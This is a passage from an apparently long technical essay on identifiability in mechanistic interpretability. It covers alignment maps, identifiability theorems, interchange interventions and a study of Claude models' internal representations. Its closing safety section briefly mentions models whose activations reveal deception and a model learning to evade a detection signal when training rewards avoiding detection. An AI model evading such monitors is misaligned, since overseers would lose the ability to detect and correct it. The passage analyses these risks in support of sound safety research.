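This map contains nothing about particular objects, so it works on any new input for which the circuit computes its two values correctly, whether the objects are shapes, faces or arrows. It also doesn't create states that occur only under intervention, since all four combinations of values occur on ordinary inputs. But nothing in the circuit after this point compares the two equalities. If we change the first value and leave the second alone, the output stays the same. When we swap L, the inverse of the map computes the new answer, which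 the circuit then copies.

The same problem arises in the third layer of the network that Sutter and colleagues trained on this task, where a non-linear map also makes the comparison instead of the network. Testing on new names can catch a map that has memorised the names in its training data, but new inputs won't expose a map that makes the comparison, because the rule it applies is as general as the algorithm. To find out whether the network or the map makes the comparison, researchers have to examine what the later layers respond to.

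## Assumptions other than linearity that restore identifiability

Requiring alignment maps to be linear rules out the map that recovered an equality by multiplying two stored values, but linearity is only one way to limit what a map can do. Statisticians faced a similar problem in trying to recover the hidden causes of data generated by unknown non-linear functions, and they have proved which extra assumptions make the answer unique. Interpretability researchers have also proposed restricting hidden states, interventions and the algorithms themselves.

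### Why independence is not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent sources from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. Suppose there are as many microphones as voices, and each records a different weighted sum of the voices. If at most one source has a normal distribution, independence alone determines the sources up to their order, sign and scale. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence is not enough if the mixing can be any invertible non-linear function.

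Two continuous signals, x₁ and x₂, are enough to show why. Define

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁) and y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

Whatever the value of x₁, y₂ has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. So y₁ and y₂ are independent, as recovered sources would be. But y₁ is x₁ on a different scale, and x₁ is still a mixture of the sources. Starting from x₂ gives another independent pair that also fails to recover the sources.

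Knowing the exact distribution of the sources doesn't restore identifiability either. Suppose the sources are two independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and we rotate each point about the origin by an angle equal to its distance from the origin. Each circle around the origin rotates as a whole, and the density is constant on each circle, so the new coordinates have the same joint distribution as the old ones. Yet each new coordinate mixes both sources. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved a more general result for disentanglement, the attempt to learn a separate coordinate for each factor behind the data. For any two or more independent continuous variables, infinitely many invertible functions preserve the joint distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere.

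The XOR task is a small example of the same ambiguity. If the input bits a and b are independent fair coin flips, then a is also independent of a XOR b, so we can't tell from independence alone whether the inputs were generated from a and b or from a and a XOR b.

### Auxiliary variables and interventions

We can add a second dataset in which a is 1 in 80% of cases and b is 1 in 70%, still independently. The answer is then 1 in 70% of the cases where a is 0 but only 30% of those where a is 1, so it is no longer independent of a. It is no longer independent of b either. Only a and b are independent of each other in both datasets, so knowing which dataset each example came from is enough to pick them out. Statisticians call such extra information an auxiliary variable.

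Khemakhem and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for continuous variables in 2020. Their model assumes that the observed data are x = f(z) + ε, where z contains n hidden variables and ε is independent noise. Given the auxiliary variable u, the hidden variables are independent and have the density

p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)),

where i runs from 1 to n and j from 1 to k. Each Qᵢ and Tᵢⱼ is a function of one hidden variable, each λᵢⱼ is a function of u, and Zᵢ(u) makes the density integrate to 1. If u changes both the mean and the variance of normal variables, for instance, k is 2 and the functions T are z and z². The theorem has four conditions:

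1. The characteristic function of the noise (its Fourier transform) is zero only on a set of measure zero.
2. The function f is injective.
3. The functions Tᵢⱼ are differentiable almost everywhere, and for each i, the functions Tᵢ₁ to Tᵢₖ are linearly independent on every set of positive measure.
4. There are nk + 1 values of u, from u₀ to uₙₖ, for which the square matrix with columns λ(uₗ) − λ(u₀) is invertible.

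Suppose that another set of functions f′, T′ and λ′ gives the same distribution of x for every u. Then there are an invertible matrix A and a vector c such that

T(f⁻¹(x)) = A T′(f′⁻¹(x)) + c

for every x that f can produce.

Condition 1 lets us remove the noise. We then subtract the log density at u₀ from that at each uₗ, which cancels every term that doesn't depend on u, including the unknown effect of f on volumes. This leaves nk linear equations, which condition 4 lets us solve, much as in Roeder and colleagues' proof for last hidden states. If k is at least 2 and the functions meet further smoothness conditions, each recovered variable corresponds to exactly one true variable. For ten normal variables whose means and variances both change, the theorem requires 21 suitable values of u.

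Causal representation learning extends this work to hidden variables that influence one another, often using data from interventions on them. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under their assumptions, two different perfect interventions on each hidden variable are enough to determine any number of these variables up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each one.

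### What carries over to a trained network

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying these methods to language models, with hidden states as the observed data. It calls for researchers to state which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish and which assumptions would narrow the choice. Its main example is the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of examples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. An identifiability theorem guarantees that the autoencoder recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it cannot separate them. Joshi and colleagues compare this problem to distinguishing two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

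A theorem of this kind could block the step in the triviality proof where φ is chosen. In Khemakhem and colleagues' model, any value of one hidden variable can occur with any values of the others. Swapping one variable's value therefore always gives a state that some natural example could have produced, so there are no intervention-only states for φ to map arbitrarily.

However, the conditions are hard to meet. The theorem assumes continuous hidden variables, but a language model's inputs are discrete. Researchers also need enough datasets, and the variables must be independent within each one. The intermediate steps of an algorithm often violate this, because one step may depend on another.

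A more basic problem is that these theorems identify the variables that generated the data, which needn't be the ones the network uses. If a network maps different inputs to different activations, condition 2 still holds after the data passes through it. Without noise, the theorem then recovers the same variables from a random network as from a trained one.

In the XOR network, identifying the variables does not identify the algorithm. The two datasets above identify a and b as the latent sources, so suppose a fixed alignment map gives each a coordinate. Replacing the base input's coordinate for a with the source input's gives the hidden state of the input that has the source input's a and the base input's b. Algorithm A, which stores a, scores 16 out of 16, although the later part of the network responds only to the answer. Algorithm B, which stores the answer, also scores 16 if we assign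 both coordinates to its variable.

Fixing the coordinates first is still useful because it prevents researchers from adjusting them to suit a favoured algorithm. But the uniqueness theorems apply only to this step, so researchers still have to show that the network uses the variables.

### Keeping swapped states natural

In the triviality proof, the inverse of φ can send a swapped state to any unused point from which the network gives the desired output. The most direct way to block this step is to require every swapped state to be one that a real input produces.

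For the XOR network, this rule reduces the 4,096 possible patterns of results to four. The four hidden states must fill a complete grid, with the stored variable along one side and everything else along the other. A 2 × 2 grid can have any two of a, b and the answer as its sides. A 1 × 4 or 4 × 1 grid copies nothing or the whole state. After a swap, the network therefore gives one of the following:

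- The base's answer
- The source's answer
- The XOR of the source's a and the base's b
- The XOR of the source's b and the base's a

Algorithm B predicts the source's answer, and algorithm A predicts the XOR of the source's a and the base's b, so the rule allows both. The rule excludes most of the arbitrary matches, but it still allows a map that does the computation in place of the network.

The rule is also too strict for most real networks. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues prove this for swaps of individual coordinates. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. Only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem. The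 rule would also reject the obvious explanation of Makelov and colleagues' toy network.

Requiring swapped states only to be close to natural ones doesn't block the proof, because the proof can place each swapped state in a small ball around a natural state that leads to the desired output, if there is one. In the XOR network, algorithm A predicts 1 for six of the 12 genuine swaps and 0 for the other six. We can place three swapped states as close as we like to each of the four natural ones and still match A perfectly. Even comparing the distributions of swapped and natural states would show almost no difference.

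Closeness is more useful with linear maps because they can't place each state separately. Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions move hidden states, using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. All three, including a version of DAS that learns how many dimensions to use, produced states further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

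To bring swapped hidden states closer to natural ones, they add a penalty when training the alignment map. The algorithm specifies which values its variables should have after a swap, and the penalty compares the swapped state with the average of natural hidden states that have those values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

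They also trained linear maps with a version of the penalty alone, on artificial data with ten classes arranged in a grid. The distance fell from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007, and IIA was about the same (0.999 against 0.997). When trained on one group of classes and tested on another, these maps worked better than those from ordinary DAS. The less natural the swapped states were in training, the worse a map tended to do on the new group.

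One weakness is that an average of natural states may not be natural. A small network in the same paper illustrates this, although the paper uses it to make a different point. The network assigns an input to class A if its score is positive. The two natural hidden states for class A score 0.25 and 0.5, but their average scores 0, like the states for class B. A penalty that pulls swapped states towards this average would pull them towards a state the network doesn't assign to class A.

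Grant and colleagues use the network to show how an intervention can activate a hidden pathway. They add the difference between the class averages to a hidden state from class B. The score rises to 0.5, but only because of a neuron that is inactive on every natural input. When they move the new state to the nearest weighted average of class A states, the effect disappears. They take this as confirmation that the hidden pathway caused it. But the nearest weighted average is the midpoint that scores 0, so the effect would have disappeared whatever its cause. The effect's dependence on a neuron that no natural input activates is better evidence for the hidden pathway.

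Unnatural states can also be harmless. The XOR network responds only to the sign of its first entry, so moving that entry from 1 to 1.5 doesn't change the output. But a change that seems harmless in one context may matter in another. Grant and colleagues extend their example by adding a number that represents the context. After the intervention, the network outputs A if this number is below 0.75, but a third class, C, if it is higher. On natural inputs, the network never outputs C when the number is below 1. They recommend reporting how far interventions move hidden states in directions that later layers use, and testing the same intervention in different contexts. They don't claim that natural states make an explanation unique, and the XOR network is a counterexample to that claim.

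### Matching the intermediate values

DAS compares only final outputs. Checking the intermediate values as well would not rule out false matches, because the map that Sutter and colleagues construct in their proof passes this check, with or without earlier interventions.

A stricter rule would require the coordinates to carry only the node's value. This blocks the step in which each coordinate encodes the whole input, but the proof doesn't need that step. In the XOR network, both algorithms still scored 16 out of 16 when the swapped coordinate held a single bit, because the spare coordinate identified the base. The network is therefore a counterexample to uniqueness under this rule.

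The stricter rule does help with networks that can't do the task. The maps that matched random networks to an algorithm scored higher than they could have by copying only the algorithm's variables. Checking for other information would have detected these maps without comparing trained and random networks.

To apply the check, researchers would have to show that no probe can extract anything else from the coordinates, but a probe may fail only because it is too weak. The check may also reject real representations. In Llama's weekday circle, the same plane reflects both the day and the degree of certainty about it, so a variable for the day that occupies the whole plane would fail.

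### Intervening on one component at a time

Another approach leaves the permitted explanations alone and adds tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an interpretability task by a set of permitted explanations, a distribution μ over the questions they should answer, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The risk of an explanation e is

L(e) = E[D(true answer, answer given by e)],

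where the average is over questions drawn from μ. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. If the questions are interchange interventions, all equally likely, and D is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, then IIA is 1 − L(e).

When at least one explanation passes every test, adding tests can only reduce the number that pass them all. The paper gives an example of a network with two redundant pathways that the usual test of a circuit can't distinguish. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't distinguish them either, but intervening on single components does.

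Here is a network that behaves in this way. It copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components, V₁ and V₂, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. To test a circuit, we set everything outside it to 0 and check whether the output still equals X. The circuit containing only V₁ passes, and so do the circuit containing only V₂ and the one containing both. The two smaller circuits are mirror images, so a preference for simplicity can't choose between them. Now let the input be 1 and set one component to 0, leaving the other alone:

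| Intervention | Network's output | Prediction using only V₁ | Prediction using only V₂ | Prediction using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set V₁ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set V₂ to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the explanation with both components survives. A preference for small circuits would have discarded it.

This doesn't work for every redundant network. Suppose a network has five copies of X and outputs the value that most of them have. An explanation that takes the majority of only three copies passes every test that changes a single component, because changing one copy never alters either majority. Setting two of those three copies to 0 when X is 1 reveals the mistake, since the network still outputs 1 but the explanation predicts 0. With more redundancy, researchers need to change more components together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*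 cautions that when redundancy depends on context, we don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

The result also does not by itself block any step of the triviality proof. If a component is a coordinate of φ, the theorem already covers swapping that component alone. The extra tests can help only if researchers define the components independently of φ, for example as neurons or attention heads. Even then, they have to decide what change in the algorithm corresponds to changing a neuron.

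If we replace the first neuron's value in the XOR network with its value from the source, the network outputs the source's answer. The second neuron is always 0, so the replacement gives the network the source's entire hidden state. Algorithm A often predicts a different output for a change in a alone. Under the formal definition of abstraction, this mismatch doesn't count against A, because the replacement also changed b and so was not an intervention on a. An intervention on the network that has no counterpart in the algorithm is not evidence for or against the algorithm.

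### Deciding in advance what counts as an intervention

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, study this problem for causal models in general. Suppose a barometer's reading causes storms in some model. If someone pushes the needle down and storms become no more frequent, we would normally conclude that the model is wrong. But we might count an action as an intervention on the reading alone only if it doesn't change how storms depend on the reading. Pushing the needle changes this dependence, so it would count as an intervention on both variables, and the model would make no false prediction about it.

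If we always interpret actions this way, no experiment can refute a model that fits the ordinary data. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this seemingly natural interpretation is circular, and that no interpretation can both avoid the circularity and satisfy all the natural requirements they list. Researchers who want causal models that experiments can refute must therefore give up at least one of these requirements.

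An unrestricted alignment map is circular in a similar way, because the algorithm's predictions determine what counts as changing a variable. If researchers instead specify the operation before they see its results, the network alone determines where a swapped state goes, so that destination can no longer be chosen to make the proof work.

The table compares this rule with others for the XOR network by the number of patterns of results that an algorithm's predictions could match. For linear maps, the count leaves out exact ties.

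| Rule | Possible patterns | Can A match? | Can B match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | 4,096 | Yes | Yes |
| Swapped states close to natural ones | 4,096 | Yes | Yes |
| Swapped states exactly natural | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Orthogonal map | 4 | No | Yes |
| Replace the first neuron | 1 | No | Yes |

Even the last rule doesn't identify a single algorithm. An algorithm that stores both input bits and then computes their XOR also predicts the source's answer whenever we replace its stored value. It matches the network as well as B does, because the first neuron has a different value for each input. The two accounts are compatible, since one just leaves out detail, but we can only use a fixed operation to distinguish between algorithms that predict different results for it.

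The main risk is that the chosen operation may be wrong. In the network that stored two bits after rotating them by 20°, replacing one neuron made a correct algorithm fail. Researchers could search for a better operation, but widening the search restores some of the freedom they wanted to remove. As a compromise, they can find the operation using one set of data and fix it before testing it on another, as Grant and colleagues did with their two groups of classes. This limits how far the operation can fit the results by chance, but there is no proof that only one algorithm will pass.

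### Constraints from linguistic theory

Knowledge of the subject matter can also limit the search. Salhan and Voudouris (2025) propose using linguistics this way in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper for a NeurIPS workshop. They argue that interpretability results are hard to reproduce and often impossible to refute because researchers can choose from an almost unlimited range of alignment maps. Researchers would instead use linguistic rules to decide which variables to look for and to predict what should happen when they change those variables.

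One of their examples is a Turkish sound rule. Before g, n becomes ŋ (the sound at the end of "sing"), so "sen" plus "ge" gives "seŋge". Before d it doesn't change, so "sen" plus "de" gives "sende". If a model has an internal feature for this rule, switching the feature off should turn "seŋge" into "senge", and switching it on before d should turn "sende" into "seŋde". Neither change should affect "kitapta", which has no n.

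These predictions are a useful and demanding test because they specify particular wrong forms and include a case in which nothing should happen. A feature that merely disrupts the model's spelling would probably fail this test.

But the predictions alone don't block the triviality proof. The theorem holds for any algorithm for the task, including one from a linguistics textbook, so an unrestricted map could produce "seŋde" and leave "kitapta" unchanged in a network that doesn't use the rule. Salhan and Voudouris also want to restrict the maps to subspaces consistent with linguistic rules, and to measure how localised each representation is. If those subspaces are linear, the restriction is a narrower form of the linearity assumption and blocks the same step of the proof.

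Linguistics shortens the list of algorithms to compare. But a model may process language correctly by rules that no linguist has described, in which case every candidate on the list would be wrong. Several linguistic theories may also predict the same forms, and the proposal includes no theorem showing that only one explanation would remain.

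## What a causal interpretability claim can support

None of the restrictions discussed so far guarantees that only one explanation will pass. But many claims about networks don't need that guarantee, and the simplest need no assumption about encoding.

### Four claims and what each assumes

Researchers often move from one of the claims in this table to the next without saying so. The table runs from weakest to strongest.

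| Claim | What it assumes beyond the measurements |
|---|---|
| This intervention changes the output | Nothing for the inputs tested |
| This subspace carries the variable | The variable has a linear subspace, and the swap works by a route the network normally uses |
| The network implements this algorithm | The permitted alignment maps suit the way the network stores information |
| This is the only algorithm it implements | The permitted maps are suitable, and something rules out every rival |

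The triviality theorem doesn't undermine the weakest claim, which is that a particular intervention has a particular effect. In the XOR network, copying the first neuron's activation from the source run to the base run produces the source's answer, whatever we assume about encoding. Saying that the neuron carries the answer is a stronger claim, because a and b can also be determined from its activation.

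With linear maps, the network implements algorithm B, which stores the answer, but not algorithm A, which stores *a*. This claim does not hold if the maps are unrestricted. The claim that B is the only algorithm the network implements fails even when we fix the operation in advance.

The dispute over GPT-2's layer 8 MLP was about the second claim in the table. Both sides accepted that the swap has an effect, so measuring the effect more precisely wouldn't have settled whether the direction represents the position of the names.

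Claims that a network lacks a variable or algorithm also depend on an assumption about how it would be encoded. A failed linear search can't rule out a variable encoded by magnitude. Unrestricted maps don't solve this problem, because every algorithm for the task can then pass the test, so the test can't show that a network lacks any of them.

### When several explanations can be true

Researchers may be wrong to seek a unique explanation of a network. A computer program can be correctly described as a sequence of machine instructions or as a procedure for sorting a list. Likewise, the detailed and coarse algorithms for hierarchical equality can both describe one network. How much detail to include depends on what the researcher wants to know, so no experiment could show that one level of detail is the right one. On this pluralist view, it is enough to identify an explanation up to a stated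 equivalence, just as it is enough for DAS to identify a subspace without fixing the axes inside it.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, turn this idea into a definition. They define an interpretation as a high-level algorithm at a chosen level of detail, and its implementations as all the circuits that some permitted alignment map matches to it. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. They measure approximate equivalence by the Hausdorff distance between the two sets, which is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. They accept that a circuit has no unique interpretation, since a different level of detail or a different alignment map gives another one.

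Having more than one explanation of a network is harmless when the explanations agree about every intervention that both describe, as the two algorithms for hierarchical equality do. Algorithms A and B for XOR disagree, and an unrestricted map makes both fit the network only by changing which operation on the network counts as the swap.

Uniqueness up to equivalence is also uninformative if every alignment map is allowed. The triviality theorem then implies that any two algorithms for a task are implemented by the same networks, namely all those that solve the task and meet the theorem's other assumptions. The distance between the two algorithms is therefore zero, so all algorithms for the task count as equivalent and the explanation is trivially unique up to equivalence.

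A related problem appears in Sun and Toneva's theory. They define the interpretive compression κ of an interpretation as the largest distance between two of its implementations. They then prove that the distance between the interpretations A₁ and A₂ of two models satisfies

d(A₁, A₂) ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_repr + e.

Here d_repr measures how badly linear transformations convert each model's hidden states into the other's, and e combines several approximation errors with the largest difference between the models' outputs. When κ₁ and κ₂ are small, similar hidden states imply similar interpretations. With unrestricted maps, κ is as large as possible and the bound gives almost no information. A proven lower bound also implies that two interpretations can't be very close if the hidden states differ by much more than the errors allow.

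Their algorithm, Congruity, tests whether two models share an interpretation without working out what it is:

1. Make two variants of each model by changing components that seem to play no part in the task. The variants should keep the original model's interpretation.
2. Check whether the two variants of the first model are at least as similar to each other as one of them is to a variant of the second model. Do the same for the variants of the second model. Score 1 for each yes.
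3. Repeat this n times and add the scores to get s.
4. Report 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If variants of the same model are always more similar, s is 2n and the result is 0. If they are more similar only half the time, s is n and the result is 1, because similarity doesn't distinguish the models.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built networks by hand for six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. Congruity therefore reflected how closely the algorithms were related, as well as whether they were the same.

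They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier researchers had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different circuit in Pythia models of several sizes. The average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium scored higher, as did Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small, and these exceptions are unexplained. If such comparisons are reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one.

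The method also makes an assumption about encoding, because it measures similarity with linear transformations. Congruity might classify two networks as different even if they use the same algorithm, because one stores its variables in separate subspaces and the other in a magnitude code. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that their measure may not suit hidden states on complicated manifolds. Congruity also requires researchers to know which components they can change without affecting the interpretation, so a mistake in finding the circuit could make the comparison wrong too.

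### Whether researchers state their assumptions

Readers can judge an encoding assumption more easily if the researchers state it. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on the assumptions its causal claims required. Six discussed some of these assumptions and four stated none. Three examined how sensitive their results were, but none tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted it.

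Lin and Liu also looked for papers that supported a causal claim with a measure of success, such as alignment accuracy or the effect of removing a component, without saying what would make that inference valid. Five did so outright and three with caveats. The other two, one of them Makelov and colleagues' paper on the subspace illusion, were mainly criticisms of existing methods.

These counts don't show how common the practice is, because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person classified them. They added a study of 30 papers, in which two coders again recorded no section on assumptions. But the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has such a section. They agreed on how well the assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of the papers. The audit makes it plausible that many papers don't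 state their assumptions, but a reliable estimate would require several people to read a random sample in full.

The proposed remedy comes from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect normally explain what allows them to infer it from the data. Lin and Liu want authors to do the following:

- Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal and, if so, what method of identification supports it.
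- List the assumptions in the main text, with reasons and evidence for each.
- Test each core assumption, examine what happens when it is violated, or say what finding would count against it.
- Explain how the conclusions would change if an important assumption failed.

Their own list of assumptions for causal abstraction leaves out the one at the centre of the dilemma, which concerns the maps allowed between network and algorithm. The listed assumptions are that the match between the two survives intervention, and that gradient descent finds genuine alignments instead of statistical artefacts. Authors could state both without mentioning that they allowed only linear maps. They should also give the class of maps, the layer and the number of dimensions assigned to each variable.

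Stating an assumption doesn't make it true, so a paper that openly assumes linearity is no more likely to be right than one that assumes it silently. A long list of assumptions may also make weak evidence look rigorous. Lin and Liu accept that sections that list assumptions could become a formality, and they want reviewers to check that these sections contain real assumptions and ways to refute them.

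The objection is correct, but disclosure is still useful because it tells other researchers what to test. For example, Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. This counts against earlier papers' unstated assumption that these autoencoders recover a model's true basic units. The benefit depends on how specific the assumption is. "Networks store information linearly" is too vague to test, but researchers can test "this variable occupies eight dimensions of the first layer" together with a proposed algorithm.

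### A claim about Claude models

We can apply these distinctions to a recent study of large production models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) claims that several of Anthropic's Claude models reason with a small set of internal representations that correspond to words the models could produce if asked. It compares this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain.

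To find these representations, they computed how a small change to the hidden state at a given layer affects the final hidden states at the same and later token positions. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts and combined it with the matrix that converts final hidden states into token scores. This gives one direction per token at each layer, called a J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of points that can be formed by adding a few of these vectors with non-negative weights.

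One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Answering requires identifying the animal as a spider, although the word never appears. At intermediate layers, the J-lens vector for "spider" was prominent. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the hidden state's coordinates along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts, the answer predicted for the swap ranked first in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for Haiku 4.5.

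We can write the swap more simply than they do. If v_s and v_t are the vectors for the original and replacement concepts, and c_s and c_t are the hidden state's coordinates along them, the new hidden state is

h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s).

The swap pushes the hidden state from one concept towards the other, by an amount that depends on how much more strongly the original concept is present.

The encoding assumption is that each concept has its own direction at a given layer, that this direction is roughly the same in different contexts, and that a J-lens vector approximates it. Gurnee and colleagues describe hidden states as sums of a few such active features. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, uses the same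 assumption to explain why the method should work. He argues that a model has to store the intermediate results of its reasoning somewhere, and that by the linear representation hypothesis it should store them as directions.

The study avoids the main problem raised by the triviality theorem. Unlike a map trained with DAS, its directions come from the model's average behaviour on unrelated prompts, so the researchers couldn't fit them to the answer 6. They chose which layers to intervene on and how strongly, but those choices allow far less freedom than an unrestricted map.

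If the encoding assumption is wrong, the success rates still measure what these swaps do, but the claim that the "spider" vector carries the concept of a spider is less secure. The vector might instead overlap with the one for "8", so that replacing it changes the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by also swapping the vectors for the answers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the sequence of layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before computing the answer.

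Nanda and two collaborators did not find this evidence in an open model. When they repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects this was because their questions were too easy and used closely related pairs such as France and Paris. They reproduced the results on translation between languages but not those on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because they made mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker. He is still convinced that models have some working memory of this kind, and regards the J-lens as an imperfect way to read it.

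Claims about what is missing from the J-space depend most on the encoding assumption. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, J-lens readouts contained no numbers, and swapping the vectors for different line lengths didn't change where the model broke the line. When the model was asked for the length of a line, the readouts did contain numbers, and the same swap changed its answer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that routine counting doesn't pass through the J-space.

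But the model must represent the count somehow, because it breaks lines in about the right place. An earlier Anthropic study analysed this kind of counting with curved manifolds, which a set of separate directions for number words may not capture. Also, if neither number is strongly present, c_s − c_t in the formula above is close to zero and the swap does almost nothing, so we would expect it to fail whether or not those vectors can affect line breaks.

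Their test with a Spanish passage is more convincing. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates in every task, so there was something to swap in each one. Replacing its vector with the one for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or an author who wrote in it. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so at least some of its use of the language doesn't depend on that vector.

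Gurnee and colleagues also asked how much of a concept's effect comes from outside the J-space. They represented each unspoken concept by the average hidden state for prompts that imply it, minus the average over all the concepts. The part of this vector in the J-space accounted for only about 10–15% of its variance, but swapping it gave the predicted answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest gave the predicted answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. This is good evidence that the J-space matters more than its share of the variance suggests. But both parts come from a linear description of the concept, so neither would include a representation that the average vector misses.

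### Interpretability as safety evidence

How much the encoding assumption matters for safety depends on the claim. Researchers can measure how often a warning signal misses bad behaviour and raises false alarms without knowing exactly what it represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, cites research in which a model's activations revealed deceptive behaviour that standard tests had missed. Such a signal can still fail on unfamiliar inputs, and a model may learn to evade it if training rewards avoiding detection.

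It is much riskier to conclude that a model is safe because nobody has found a dangerous mechanism. In their survey, Barez and colleagues call false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability. In their hypothetical example, researchers report that a model has no circuit for deception after examining only 30% of its computation. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they searched, for instance by reporting that they found no such circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores.

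A report of what a search covered must also state which forms of encoding it tested. If a team used only linear maps and found nothing, it should report that it found no linear representation of the variable and give the largest number of dimensions it tried. With similar care, Gurnee and colleagues recommend their J-space method as an aid to monitoring but do not claim that it is sufficient, because a harmful habit might become automatic and bypass the J-space, or might involve a concept that no single token names.

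Flexible maps could make an unsafe model look safe. Suppose a developer uses a very flexible non-linear map to show that a network matches a harmless algorithm with an IIA of 100%. Under the theorem's assumptions, some map would give this result for any network that behaves correctly on the tested inputs, including one that behaves dangerously on others. The match would therefore add no evidence beyond the ordinary behavioural test. The same method could match a harmless network to an algorithm with a variable labelled "intention to deceive", as long as the algorithm's outputs matched the network's.

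Barez and colleagues propose testing whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, sufficient for it and specific to it. These tests are useful but don't identify an algorithm. A redundant component can also appear unnecessary, so a safety team that removed one copy of a harmful mechanism would have to check that another copy hadn't taken over.

Even careful explanations may need revision. The survey describes networks trained on group operations, which generalise operations such as addition. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of how these networks work in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and a third team later found both incomplete. Barez and colleagues therefore treat mechanistic findings as the best explanation of the current evidence, and recommend using them alongside behavioural tests, adversarial evaluation and,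 where possible, formal verification.

### A well-qualified claim

Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small shows what a suitably limited claim might look like. A typical short version would be "GPT-2 stores the position of the names in this direction". Makelov and colleagues' results support a more careful statement:

On test prompts about gifts, swapping the value along one direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream after layer 8 made the model name the wrong person 74.8% of the time. This is the error expected if the model uses an algorithm that stores the position of the names. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect where the three main name-copying heads attend reduced the rate to 63.1%. If the model stores the position along a single direction at this point, these results are good evidence that this direction carries it. They don't rule out that the position is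 also stored elsewhere or that another algorithm fits. The claim would be weaker if the same search worked equally well on copies of the model with random weights, or if the direction failed on new names that the model itself handles correctly. If the model stores the position in another form, the measured effects are still valid, but the direction may capture only part of the representation or change the output through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.
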